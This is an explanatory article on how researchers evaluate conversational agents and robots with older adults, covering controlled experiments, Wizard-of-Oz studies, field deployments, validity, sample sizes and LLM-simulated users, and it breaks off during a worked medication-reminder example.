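# Evaluating conversational agents with older adults: experiments, Wizard-of-Oz studies and field deployments

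## What is being evaluated, and how do studies of it differ?

A conversational agent is software or a robot that interacts with people in ordinary language, by text or speech. The idea goes back to ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of what a person typed and using fixed rules to turn them into a reply. For about twenty years, researchers have tested such agents with older people, hoping the agents could keep them company, encourage them to take a daily walk or remind them to take their medication. Some newer agents use a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to produce open-ended replies. The conclusions a study can support about any of these agents depend a good deal on who took part and how the researchers set up the interaction.

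### The agents and their jobs

An, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health*, reviewed 72 papers and grouped the agents by how people interact with them. Chatbots communicate only through text. Voice assistants work mainly through speech, and most in these papers are commercial smart speakers such as Google Home or Amazon Echo. Embodied conversational agents have a body, either a figure on a screen or a robot. Screen figures account for 24 of the 72 papers, voice assistants for 21, robots for 15 and chatbots for 11, and one paper combined voice and text. Earlier studies mostly examined screen figures, but since 2019 interest has shifted to voice assistants and chatbots.

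Agents with bodies are harder to evaluate. *Interactive Communication* (2025) points out that an accurate language model can still come across as socially inappropriate when its voice, facial expression, timing or gaze does not fit the situation. Someone may therefore give a talking robot a low rating because of its gaze, even if they liked everything it said.

An and colleagues also counted papers by the agent's role. The most common roles were companion (17 papers) and coach for things like exercise and diet (16), followed by general health assistant (12), therapist (9), source of health information (9), monitor of symptoms or mental state (6) and helper with a particular disease (3). Medication reminders appear as one function of a general assistant, alongside games and health advice. What counts as success depends on the role. A coach succeeds if people walk more, for example, while a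 monitor succeeds if its assessment agrees with a clinician's, even if people don't enjoy talking to it.

Two agents with the same job can differ in who speaks first. In *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2026) review eight years of their work from before and after LLMs arrived. Their earlier studies used a Google Home, which waited for a command and either matched it to a template or failed. Their current agent, Robin, runs on an LLM, starts a conversation twice a day at times the user has picked, and has held exchanges of more than five minutes. The team used to count user commands, but almost immediately found this measure inadequate for Robin. If someone hears the morning check-in, learns all they needed and says nothing, the log shows no interaction by the user.

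Agents also differ in how tightly their makers script them. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a voice agent called ARC with 80 older people. ARC leads sessions with a set goal and required steps, such as practising a memory strategy, so the researchers could check the transcripts for steps it had left out. Evaluators of an open-ended companion have no such checklist and must decide for themselves what a good conversation would have contained.

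### What age changes

Researchers do not agree on who counts as an older adult. Among the studies that An and colleagues reviewed, the minimum age was 50, 55, 60 or 65. In those that reported an age range, the youngest participant was between 50 and 77 and the oldest between 67 and 98. These differences matter because hearing, speech, memory, experience with technology and living situation vary widely among older people, and each can change what a study measures.

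A voice agent has to decide when a person has finished talking, usually by waiting for a stretch of silence. Viranda and colleagues set ARC to wait three seconds, because older people may speak more slowly, pause for longer and begin more softly. A shorter wait might have cut some of them off, and the study would then have recorded a poor conversation caused by one setting. Hearing loss can also mislead researchers, since a participant who misses half a question may give an answer that looks like confusion. Accent matters too, as in research cited by An and colleagues where a voice assistant failed to understand the accents and dialects of Black older adults.

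When a person has memory problems, the user being studied may be a pair of people rather than one. Zubatiy and colleagues had placed their earlier speakers with people who had mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline in memory or thinking that is less severe than dementia. Each person took part with a care partner, a relative or friend who supports them and may also use the agent. The rigid commands were hard to learn, and care partners tended to take over the work. The team treated each pair as a single unit because a husband, for example, can benefit from a reminder his wife sets up even if he never speaks to the device.

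Participants' experience with technology is easy to overlook because recruitment often selects for it. Viranda and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online recruitment service for research, and 88.8% of their participants had already used an LLM-based agent. When participants have never spoken to a machine, the results of a first session reflect both the agent and the process of learning to use it. Living situation also affects the data. The log from a person who lives alone is fairly clean, but in a shared flat or a care home, spouses, visitors and staff may also talk to the device, and researchers then have to work out who said what.

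Screening removes much of this variation. Nine of the studies in the review by An and colleagues required participants to be healthy in some specific respect, such as having no mental illness or having good hearing and vision. Screening makes sessions run more smoothly, but it often excludes the people the agent was meant to help. Viranda and colleagues eventually intend ARC for people with MCI, but they first tested it with a broader group aged 65 to 80 and explicitly do not extend the results to people with MCI.

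### Sessions, wizards and homes

In a controlled session, researchers set the conditions under which people interact with the agent, keeping the task, the instructions and often the room the same.

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a person called the wizard, who is usually hidden, performs some or all of the agent's functions. The wizard's role can range from a few scripted lines and gestures to full control of a robot, according to *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021). The method lets researchers study exchanges that a robot cannot yet manage alone.

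In a field deployment, people use the agent where they live, for days to months. The earlier studies by Zubatiy and colleagues are typical of open-ended deployments. The team put a commercial speaker in the homes of 26 pairs for ten weeks each, set no tasks, and collected 9,328 logged interactions and 26 interviews.

These labels overlap because they describe different features of a study. "Controlled" refers to how much the researchers fix in advance, "Wizard-of-Oz" to who produces the replies, and "field" to where the agent is. In 2012 Laura Pfeifer Vardoulakis and colleagues ran a Wizard-of-Oz study that was also a field deployment. They tested a companion agent in older people's homes for a week while a researcher chose its replies remotely. *Smart Conversational Agents for Reminiscence* (2018) and *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026) both describe the study.

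A randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to the agent or to a comparison condition, does not need a laboratory either. The review by An and colleagues includes one that tested a robot in care homes. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* covers a 12-week comparison in private homes, in which two groups of people living alone with chronic pain used different versions of a twice-daily voice routine. The ARC study falls somewhere in between, because participants talked to ARC remotely, on their own tablets, but followed a fixed programme of two sessions a day for three days. Checking separately what was controlled, how the replies were produced and where the study took place is more reliable than trusting the label in a study's title.

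### One reminder agent in three studies

Suppose a company builds a kitchen speaker that announces when the morning tablets are due and asks for a spoken confirmation. The company would want to test a common claim, that the speaker helps people take their medication.

Three kinds of validity bear on any test of that claim. Internal validity is how far a study shows that the agent, and nothing else, caused the observed difference. External validity is how far the result holds for other people, places, times and versions of the agent. Construct validity is how far a measure captures what it is named after. Usage varies a little between fields. Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2019), writing about social media research in *Social Data*, use "internal validity" more broadly, to mean whether the analysis leads correctly from the measurements to the conclusions.

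In a hypothetical controlled session, forty people come to a university and are randomly assigned either a smart speaker or an ordinary kitchen timer. Everyone works on a jigsaw and, at each signal, moves a sweet from a pillbox to a dish. Internal validity is good because the groups differ at the start only by chance and the rest of the hour is the same for everyone. If the speaker group remembers more often, the speaker is probably the reason. Construct validity is weaker because moving a sweet on cue is only a little like taking a tablet. It involves no side effects, no empty packet and no doubt about whether one has already taken it. External validity is weaker still because the study covers one hour in a quiet room, with people who were fit and curious enough to make the trip.

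Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) explain in *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference* that most experiments are local. They usually test one version of a treatment in one setting, at one point in time, with whichever people were convenient to recruit, but readers nearly always want to draw wider conclusions. Timing is a particular problem for software agents, because the maker may replace the tested version within months.

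In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden researcher, the "wizard", listens from the next room and picks the agent's replies. A participant who says, "I think I had that one with breakfast," gets a sensible answer because a person understood the remark. The company can learn from this whether people want such an answer, but it learns much less about its own product. This is a problem with the construct validity of the cause. Shadish and colleagues describe a similar problem at a Montreal hospital, where nurses gave patients some basic facts about surgery and a tour of the building. If only the facts had sped up recovery, "patient education" would have been too broad a name for what worked. "Reminder agent" may likewise be a misleading name for a synthetic voice whose replies are picked by a researcher. Internal validity can also suffer if the wizard knows which participants belong to which group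 and takes more care with some of them.

**A field deployment.** Finally, the speaker goes into twelve homes for eight weeks. Participants missed five doses a month beforehand and miss two a month by the end. They are now taking real tablets in their own homes. But a daughter may have started to phone in the mornings, a pharmacist may have simplified the prescription, or people may have taken more care because they knew someone would count the tablets. Without a comparison group, researchers cannot separate these explanations from the effect of the speaker, so internal validity is weak. Recruiting more homes and randomly choosing half of them to receive a plain alarm instead would solve much of this problem without bringing anyone into a laboratory.

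Construct validity can fail at home too, often in how researchers interpret logs. Zubatiy and colleagues report on a real medication reminder that seven pairs, each a person with MCI and a care partner, used over 20 weeks. About 38% of all user interactions arose from misunderstandings, with people repeating themselves, rephrasing, or asking why the reminder had come. Using the number of interactions to measure engagement would have counted these misunderstandings as engagement.

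A home setting does not guarantee external validity. *How to Assess the External Validity and Model Validity of Therapeutic Trials* separates whether a result applies to other people from whether it applies to other situations, two questions that "external validity" usually combines. Testing a smart speaker in twelve homes instead of a laboratory helps show whether the results apply to other situations, but does little to show whether they apply to other people if all twelve homes belong to retired teachers with good broadband. Researchers often call home studies "ecologically valid", which blurs this distinction. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* gives examples of researchers applying the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, results and even theories, often without defining it clearly.

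### Which studies exist, and whom they describe

An and colleagues give the most detailed count of methods. They searched seven databases in 2022 and again in 2024. The 72 papers they reviewed contain 78 user studies, because four papers report more than one. Of the 72 papers, 28 are quantitative, 20 qualitative and 24 mixed. Among the quantitative papers, 26 used experiments, one used a questionnaire and one analysed logs. Five of the 26 experiments took place in the field, and two used the Wizard-of-Oz method.

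The last two figures cover only the purely quantitative experiments, about four in five of which took place outside the field, so they do not show that field and Wizard-of-Oz studies are rare overall. The review counts the week-long study by Vardoulakis and colleagues, which used a human operator, among the qualitative papers. It does not give these figures for the 24 mixed-methods papers, 14 of which combined an experiment with interviews. On chatbots in particular, *Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent-Grandchild Relationships* (2026) also notes that few studies have looked at older people's use in everyday settings.

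The same review shows who took part, and how often the papers left that out.

| Characteristic | Studies that report it (of 78) | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 78 | 3 to 301 people, mean 38.5; fewer than 50 in 65 studies |
| Gender | 66 | about 66% women on average; women in the majority in 59 studies |
| Health | 38 | 14 studies recruited people with a health condition, mainly cognitive or mental |
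| Living situation | 34 | 14 studies of people living alone, 7 in care facilities |
| Education | 27 | on average 44% with high school or less |
| Income | 7 | 3 studies focused on people with low incomes |

The mean sample size is 38, but the typical study is smaller because a few large studies raise the mean (the standard deviation is 57). Even a sample of 38 gives imprecise estimates. If half the participants like the agent, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points in either direction, and that assumes random sampling, which few studies use. If the participants are split into two groups of 19, the study has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect for almost any intervention. Small samples are less of a limitation for interviews, since ten conversations can reveal that a problem exists, though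 not how common it is.

These samples most reliably represent women of around seventy who were willing to volunteer, above all in the United States, with Japan a distant second. Women outnumber men in later life, which explains part of the imbalance, but an average sample contains about 13 men, too few to analyse on their own. Only a third of the studies report education, and in those studies nearly half the participants, on average, had gone no further than high school, so An and colleagues' description of the participants as highly educated seems a little strong. The gaps in the reporting may matter more than the averages. Only seven studies report income, and without it a reader who works with poor tenants cannot judge whether a result would hold for them.

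The review covers only health-related uses in peer-reviewed, English-language publications, so it might not include a study of a speaker that only plays music or reads the news. It describes its papers as published before 2024, although a handful are dated 2024, so LLM-based agents were still very new. The review excluded one paper on a companion that ran on ChatGPT because experts had evaluated it, with no older participants.

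Later reviews suggest that there are still few studies. Kim and Choi (2025), in *Age-Sensitive Usability in Conversational AI Agents*, started with 873 journal articles and ended with 15 that targeted older adults or reported on them separately. The 2026 meta-analysis *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found eight randomised controlled trials of effects on depressive symptoms or loneliness, with 611 participants in total. Reviews' inclusion criteria limit the evidence further. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a review from January 2026, covers robots, chatbots and on-screen characters, and includes designs ranging from randomised trials to single-group before-and-after studies. It excludes people with cognitive impairment or dementia, so its pooled results cannot be generalised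 to them.

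## What can a single controlled session show?

A controlled session can last from a few minutes to a couple of hours. Such sessions are good for narrow comparisons, such as whether people make fewer mistakes with one version of a reminder than with another. They are much worse at predicting whether anyone will still use the agent a month later.

### From hypothesis to debriefing

Suppose the company with the kitchen speaker wants to know how to word its reminders. One version says only that it is time for the morning tablets, and the other names each tablet and its colour.

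The researchers start with a testable hypothesis that people will open the right pillbox compartment more often when the speaker names the tablet. They also choose one main outcome before collecting data. A study that tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result even if the two versions work equally well.

The versions, which researchers call conditions, should differ only in the feature under test, so the voice, volume and pauses stay the same. Researchers then assign participants to versions at random. Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025) had to do without both safeguards in *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*. They tested a talking robot at a geriatric day hospital in Paris, first with an older dialogue system and some months later with an LLM. The share of exchanges in which the robot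 gave a relevant answer rose from 25% to 74.5%. But different patients took part in the two periods, and the team had also improved the robot's transcription display and vision software. The LLM is probably the main reason for such a large increase, but its effect cannot be separated from those of the other changes. The analysis also leaves out 13 of the 41 recruits, some because the robot malfunctioned or because they refused to engage with it, which probably makes the robot's results look better.

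Participants need practice before measurement begins, because otherwise a session partly measures how quickly they learn to use an unfamiliar device. *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors* reports that the 21 older people who tried a task a second time were 7 seconds faster on average, and the five aged 70 to 74 were 32 seconds faster. The task took about 100 seconds the first time.

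Franz, Neves and colleagues (2019), in *Why and How Think-Alouds with Older Adults Fail*, tested a tablet email app with 12 frail older people at a Canadian care home. The app was not a conversational agent, but the sessions ran much as they would for one. The researchers printed five tasks on cards and put the easiest first so that nobody would lose confidence. This order leaves the hardest task for when people are most tired, so a failure there could come from either difficulty or tiredness. The team planned for about 15 minutes of tasks, but the sessions averaged 36 minutes.

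Researchers record performance during the tasks and usually collect ratings afterwards. One standard questionnaire, the System Usability Scale (SUS), has ten statements and yields a score from 0 to 100. The usual average is 68. The session ends with a debriefing, in which the researchers explain the study's purpose, ask what participants thought it was, and reveal any deception, such as a hidden operator. They can also tell older participants that the mistakes were the product's fault. Franz and colleagues interviewed six usability experts, who warned that a bad session can damage someone's confidence with technology for a long time.

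### One version each, or all of them?

Each participant uses one version in a between-person design and every version in a within-person design, which lets researchers compare the same person's results across versions. Someone with poor hearing will do badly with both reminders, but in a within-person design this doesn't obscure the difference between them. However, using the first version changes how people handle the second, because they may have learned the task, become tired, or begun to judge later versions against the first.

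The usual remedy is to vary the order. With two versions, half the participants start with each. With more versions, researchers often use a balanced Latin square, a set of orders in which every version appears equally often in each position and follows each of the others equally often. *Beyond Words (2026)* describes an online experiment that used one. Each participant talked to three voice assistants in three kinds of scenario, making nine combinations.

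Varying the order cancels order effects only if they are equally large in both directions. If the reminder that names the tablet also teaches people which compartment is which, those who hear it first will do well with the vague reminder too. Those who start with the vague reminder get no such help with the other one, so the effects don't cancel and the vague reminder looks better than it is. Researchers can check for this by analysing only the first version each person used, but that leaves them with a small between-person study.

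Fatigue can rule out a within-person design. Franz and colleagues compared three ways of getting people to talk through what they were doing, but gave each person only one because they expected the tests to be tiring. One man with Parkinson's disease said that after 10 or 15 minutes his hands were tense and starting to shake.

Mixed designs are a compromise in which each participant sees every version of some features but only one version of others. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 older adults storyboards in which a voice assistant explained its reminders and alerts. Each participant saw only one of four assistant personalities, but saw explanations based on two sources of information, in both routine and emergency situations. Showing each participant one personality also helps hide the study's purpose, because anyone who saw a warm assistant and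 then a cold one could easily guess what the researchers were interested in.

### How many people?

How large a study needs to be depends on the size of the difference it needs to detect. Researchers express this as a standardised difference (*d*), which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. SUS scores in the studies below have a standard deviation of about 18, so a *d* of 0.5 is about nine points.

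For two separate groups, the number needed in each is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For *d* = 0.5 the formula gives 63 people per group, and a small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the sample raises this to 64, or 128 in total.

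When everyone uses both versions, researchers analyse the difference between each person's two scores. The standard deviation of that difference is √(2(1 − *r*)) times the standard deviation of the scores, where *r* is the correlation between the two scores. If *r* is 0.5, the multiplier is 1, and the study needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² people, or 34 after the correction.

| Standardised difference | Total needed, one version each | Total needed, both versions each (*r* = 0.5) |
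|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 352 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 15 |

The saving depends on how strongly the scores correlate. For a difference of 0.5, the within-person design needs about 15 people if the correlation is 0.8 and about 65 if it is zero.

The typical study in An and colleagues' review falls well short of the middle column. With 18 people per group, for example, a study can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.95 standard deviations, or 17 points on the SUS. It will detect a true difference of 0.5 only about three times in ten. When it does, it will overstate the effect by at least a third, because with groups that small only an observed difference of about 0.68 or more counts as significant.

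### Two chatbots and no untreated group

Bennion, Hardy and colleagues (2020) ran one of the larger single-session experiments with older people, reported in *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving*. They compared ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitates a therapist, with a newer chatbot called MYLO (Manage Your Life Online), which detects key terms in what people type and asks questions about them. They changed ELIZA's layout to match MYLO's so that people would judge the conversation rather than the layout.

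The 112 participants came from the University of the Third Age, an educational movement for retired people. They were aged 51 to 90, had no diagnosed mental disorder, and had a problem that was distressing them. Everything happened online. Participants rated their distress from 0 to 10, and software then randomly assigned them to a chatbot and emailed them a login. They had 24 hours to start a conversation, with a suggested maximum length of 20 minutes. They answered more questions immediately after the conversation and again two weeks later. The table gives averages for the 94 people, 47 per group, who completed all three sets of questions.

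| Measure | MYLO | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|
| Distress before (0–10) | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Distress straight after | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Distress two weeks later | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Helpfulness straight after (0–10) | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Usability (SUS, 0–100) | 63.6 | 57.0 |
| Minutes in conversation | 24 | 15 |

Distress was the main outcome, and the abstract reports that it was significantly lower in the MYLO group at follow-up. The evidence for this is weak. The one-point gap is a standardised difference of about 0.41, but groups of 47 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.58 or more. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to two points. The p-value is just under 0.05, so the result would not remain significant after correction for comparing the groups at three time points.

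The team calculated that it needed at least 104 people, based on an earlier student trial in which the two chatbots differed by 0.31 standard deviations. A simple comparison of two averages would need about 165 people per group to detect a difference that small. Measuring the same people repeatedly can reduce that number, but the team calls the study somewhat underpowered.

Dropout also makes the result less certain. The final comparison is missing 12 of the 59 people assigned to MYLO and 6 of the 53 assigned to ELIZA. If the people who disliked MYLO most were the most likely to leave, the results from the remaining 47 would make it look better than it was.

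Distress fell sharply in both groups, but the study cannot show that the chatbots helped, because everyone used one. People joined while something was bothering them, and a problem that feels like a 6 today will often feel like a 4 in two weeks, even without a chatbot. The authors raise this possibility and recommend adding an untreated group, which would fit better in a randomised trial lasting weeks.

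Comparing two chatbots, here MYLO and ELIZA, can show whether one does better than the other. ELIZA is quite a demanding comparison because it also gets people to put their problem into words, so any advantage for MYLO has to come from something more than that. The clearest result is that people found MYLO more helpful, though they still gave it less than 3 out of 10.

### A workshop and a rating task

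Two studies from 2026 also collected older people's judgements on a single occasion, but each had much less control over some part of the process.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Cognitive Gap*, held a 90-minute workshop for 35 residents of a retirement community in the Pacific Northwest. Residents had a 30-minute introduction to LLMs, watched a 15-minute demonstration of a voice-enabled chatbot for community information, and then spent 45 minutes trying it on whatever they liked. Twenty-five filled in the surveys. They gave the chatbot an average score of 60.5 on the System Usability Scale, and their agreement that they understood why it gave certain answers rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale.

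The workshop had no comparison group, and half an hour of teaching about LLMs could easily account for the rise on its own. The average change of 0.93 also appears to describe fewer than half of the residents who came. If everyone answered in whole points, 25 pairs of answers cannot produce that average, and the only smaller numbers of pairs that can are 14 and 15. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ten who skipped the surveys may have been the most apprehensive, and that the scores could be a best case.

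They also report that usability scores fell with age (r = −0.50) and describe this as a "usability cliff" at 80. Only 24 people gave their age, so the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.12 to −0.75. The decline is probably real, but a correlation cannot show whether scores drop sharply at 80 or fall steadily with age. The workshop was most useful for finding specific problems. Residents said that scrolling was tedious and double-clicking was hard, which researchers can act on without a control group.

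In *Helping the Helper*, Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026) asked 34 older adults to rate solutions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written for technology problems. The problems came from an earlier diary study with 27 other people. The raters read each solution and said whether they could follow it. The abstract reports that they found the solutions "highly actionable (94.7%)", a figure that combines the 81.6% who answered "yes" with the 13.1% who answered "maybe".

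The raters also saw only solutions that experts had judged correct, and about 69% of GPT-4o's solutions passed that check. Multiplying 69% by 81.6% suggests that about 56% of the original problems would lead to a correct solution that a reader felt able to follow. Some of those readers might still be unable to carry out the solution on their own phones. The ratings do show whether the wording is clear, which is useful to know before building anything, but not whether the system would have understood these 34 people, who never talked to it.

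### Tasks, helpers and polite participants

The diary study also shows how much better an assigned task can make an agent look. Participants sent in 57 of their own questions about their devices, in their own words, and 24 lacked essential context. When the team typed questions from this collection into Google as written, the results contained a correct solution 35% of the time, compared with 69% after GPT-4o had asked for missing details and rewritten the questions clearly. Participants given a task card with the instruction to ask how to enlarge the text in the Kindle app already have much of that detail and clear wording.

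Having a researcher in the room also changes what people say. Sharifi and colleagues sorted the diary questions into types and found only four in which people asked whether they were doing something correctly. This type was the most common in an earlier study that used the same categories, and the team suggests that participants in that study were seeking reassurance from the researcher beside them.

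Researchers also find it hard not to help. Franz and colleagues told participants to ask only when stuck, but most involved the researcher anyway, and the researchers often felt they had to offer encouragement to keep stress down. One woman said she had completed the tasks "after a while" but that the researcher had to fix her mistakes. If a study records that as a success, its completion rate partly reflects the researcher's help. Studies can avoid this by recording separately what people did alone, with a hint and with hands-on help. Pairing participants can also reduce their reliance on the researcher. All four people who worked in pairs finished every task without the researcher, although the team chose the pairs based on circumstances, not at random.

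Demand characteristics are cues that reveal to participants what the researcher hopes to find and so influence their behaviour. For example, a researcher gives such a cue by bringing in a robot and asking whether it was good company. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments (2024)* argues that researchers often leave these cues uncontrolled in computer studies because they assume that a computerised procedure prevents bias and that only ratings are at risk. They therefore take particularly little care to control the cues when measuring performance.

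*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments (2025)* offers good evidence against the concern about demand characteristics. Some of its 2,254 participants learned the hypothesis before dividing money, judging a moral dilemma or taking part in an exercise on attitudes towards a group. This changed what they believed the study was about, but did not detectably change their behaviour or attitudes. The result makes demand characteristics a weaker objection to an online study like Bennion and colleagues' than to a session in a care home. The experiments also tested the effect of knowing the hypothesis, which is different from not wanting to disappoint someone who has visited every week for three months.

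This kind of politeness appeared in the care home. One woman called the email app "amazing" at the start of her test but turned out to have large gaps in her understanding of it, even after three months of use. Several others apologised for doing badly or explained that they had never used the video feature. An expert in the interviews also described participants praising a product and then showing frustration and confusion.

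First impressions of an agent may not last. Mathur and colleagues cite work by Shahid and colleagues in which older adults preferred different assistant personalities in brief laboratory sessions than in longer use at home. Bennion and colleagues asked participants again after two weeks whether they would use the chatbot for another problem, but participants were answering from memory of a single conversation.

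### Do older people rate usability too kindly?

*Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns (2026)* cites Stigall and Caine's finding that in most studies older adults took longer or made more errors with voice interfaces than younger adults, although a minority found no difference. If older participants rated products more generously than their performance justified, usability scores would systematically hide problems.

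But ratings usually fall when people struggle. *Usability of a Tablet-Based Cognitive Assessment Administered by Medical Assistants* reports average SUS scores of 81 among patients at low risk of MCI and 55 among those at high risk. Older patients also gave lower scores. When the Paris robot answered more questions properly, its average SUS score rose from 40 to 60. People gave ELIZA 1.4 out of 10 for helpfulness, perhaps because they felt less need to be polite on a web form than they would have with a person.

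None of this rules out a smaller bias. A score of 55 might still be generous from someone who could barely use the device. To find out, researchers would need to compare ratings from older and younger people who performed equally well. Some participants clearly praise things they cannot use, but this evidence only weakly supports the idea that older people are lenient in general. Reporting each person's rating next to their task results would at least show the mismatches.

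### Simulated older users

Some researchers now run sessions without human participants by instructing an LLM to play the user. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations (2026)* includes an "older user" among its test characters for websites. The prompt describes a retiree in their 70s with digital skills typical for that age, but doesn't specify what those skills are. Sharifi and colleagues expected such a description to produce stereotypes, so they generated artificial help requests by giving the model real diary questions to imitate. Two experts judged 40 of a sample of 50 requests likely to have come from an older person.

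Few studies directly compare simulated users with real ones. One of the most informative, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), had people and simulated users complete the same shopping tasks, such as returning an order, with a customer service agent. The American participants included people aged 55 and over. The simulated users had no assigned age, so the study tests whether a generic simulated user can stand in for older people, not whether a simulated older person can.

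The simulated user was a poor substitute for real users, and a worse one for some groups than others. The team measured the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users across six levels of difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 14.5 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.5 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the second group had only 22 people. The agent succeeded 52% of the time with the first group and 33% with the second, a difference that tests with a single simulated user cannot show.

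Some of the gap probably comes from the method. The researchers sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, and an agent that can solve a task one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Some tasks in the "0%" group were therefore easier than they looked, and real users would have scored above 0% on them in any case.

Simulated users were also more polite than real users, with 39% of their turns polite against 20%, and they asked questions about twice as often. In a sample of failed conversations, the researchers traced 62% of the failures with real people to the user, for example to a misunderstanding or a partly followed instruction, but only 40% of those with simulated users. A developer relying on simulation would therefore see too few failures caused by user confusion. *Interactive Visual Gym (2026)* reports that simulated users in virtual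 worlds talked far more often than real participants, who mostly worked in silence.

Simulation is still useful for screening an agent before testing it with people. *Bridging HCI and AI Research for the Evaluation of Conversational SE Assistants (2025)* cites work by De Wit in which simulated conversations helped researchers find several usability problems in a conversational agent. *UXAgent (2025)* proposes piloting a study with simulated users to improve its design before real people take part. For an agent meant for older people, researchers could use simulation to check whether it handles vague or rambling requests, skips required steps, or gets stuck in a loop. A text simulation cannot show whether people can hear the agent, or whether a resident in her eighties can manage the double-click that starts the conversation.

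## How is a Wizard-of-Oz study run?

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a person called the wizard performs the functions the agent lacks, so participants can talk to an agent that nobody has built yet. What the wizard can hear and say largely determines what kind of agent participants experience.

### A kiosk, a typewriter and a calendar

*Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014) traces the method back to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal tested a self-service machine for airline tickets. A human operator secretly handled the machine's communication with the booking system. In 1983 Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz studied how many imperfections people would tolerate in a "listening typewriter". People dictated into a microphone while a typist in the next room typed what they said. Any word outside a fixed dictionary appeared on the speaker's screen as a row of Xs, so speakers faced the kind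 of limits a real speech recogniser would have had.

J. F. Kelley named the method the same year, after the man behind the screen in L. Frank Baum's novel. Kelley was developing a calendar program that could understand ordinary English. In the first run, the experimenter did all the language processing. In the second, 15 people used a partly working program, while the experimenter stepped in to keep the dialogue going and added to the program's dictionaries. Each new participant used fewer new words. Six more people then tested the finished program.

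Kelley's program was meant to change from one participant to the next because the aim was to build it. In a study that compares two versions of an agent, however, the wizard needs to behave the same way every time.

### Deciding what the wizard does

A voice agent has to recognize what someone says, interpret it, choose a reply and speak it. The wizard can do any or all of these. For *Effects of communication style, anthropomorphic setting and individual differences on older adults*, researchers recorded every line in advance in a synthetic voice, and the wizard played them to older participants through a small speaker. They did this because they considered commercial voice assistants too inaccurate and wanted to give different groups different styles of conversation. The wizard in *The Value of a Virtual Assistant to Improve Engagement* had a bigger role. A camera tracked her face and head,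 and an on-screen assistant copied her movements live as it guided people through memory and attention exercises.

Researchers limit what the wizard can say far more often than what the wizard can understand. *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 experiments with robots. About 91% restricted the wizard's output but only 11% restricted what the wizard could recognise, so the "robot" in a typical study understood people as well as a human does and replied from a short list.

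The script sets out what the agent says at each point, including when it has not understood. It also needs a rule for answering remarks it doesn't cover, such as giving a fixed apology or typing a short reply. Without such a rule, wizards tend to be too helpful. Pettersson and Wik describe a special educator who, as wizard, started chatting with a participant in much too human a way. Some months into that project, the team stopped letting the wizard see or hear the test room. The wizard then received only the participant's mouse movements, as a real program would have.

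Wizards then need practice, and the pilot should include someone who has never seen the script. In a 2013 university course, four of 12 student groups gave users a "Quit" option but had prepared nothing to show when someone chose it. They noticed the omission as soon as they tested with an outsider.

Most studies need at least two researchers. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020) analysed their own 21-participant study of a supposedly voice-controlled robot vacuum cleaner. One researcher stood beside the participant and explained each task from a written protocol. The wizard sat in the same room with a laptop, appearing only to observe, and used the same protocol to anticipate what the participant might ask for. The researchers kept a second vacuum cleaner ready in case the first broke down. The wizard can also work remotely. In *Exploring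 the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), the wizard joined a video call under the name "Agent" with the camera off and typed messages that software read aloud.

A good log records separately what the participant said, what the wizard received and what the wizard sent, with the time of each. Without these separate records, researchers can't tell whether a bad reply came from a faulty transcript, a gap in the script or a mistake by the wizard. Researchers usually tell participants about the wizard during the debriefing.

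### One missed pill, two agents

Suppose the kitchen speaker reminds Ruth, who is 81, to take her morning tablets. She answers that she skipped the white one because it makes her dizzy when she stands up.

In the first version of the study, the wizard reads an automatic transcript and has four buttons: repeat the reminder, postpone it, ask whether Ruth has taken the tablets, or ask her to repeat herself. The wizard understands the problem but has no button for it. After a few seconds the speaker offers to remind Ruth again in half an hour, and she says that's fine. The log records a successfully postponed reminder.

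In the second version, the wizard hears Ruth's voice and can say anything. The speaker asks how long she has been dizzy and suggests ringing the pharmacist today. Ruth mentions that she fell in March. The conversation in the log is now longer and includes important medical information.

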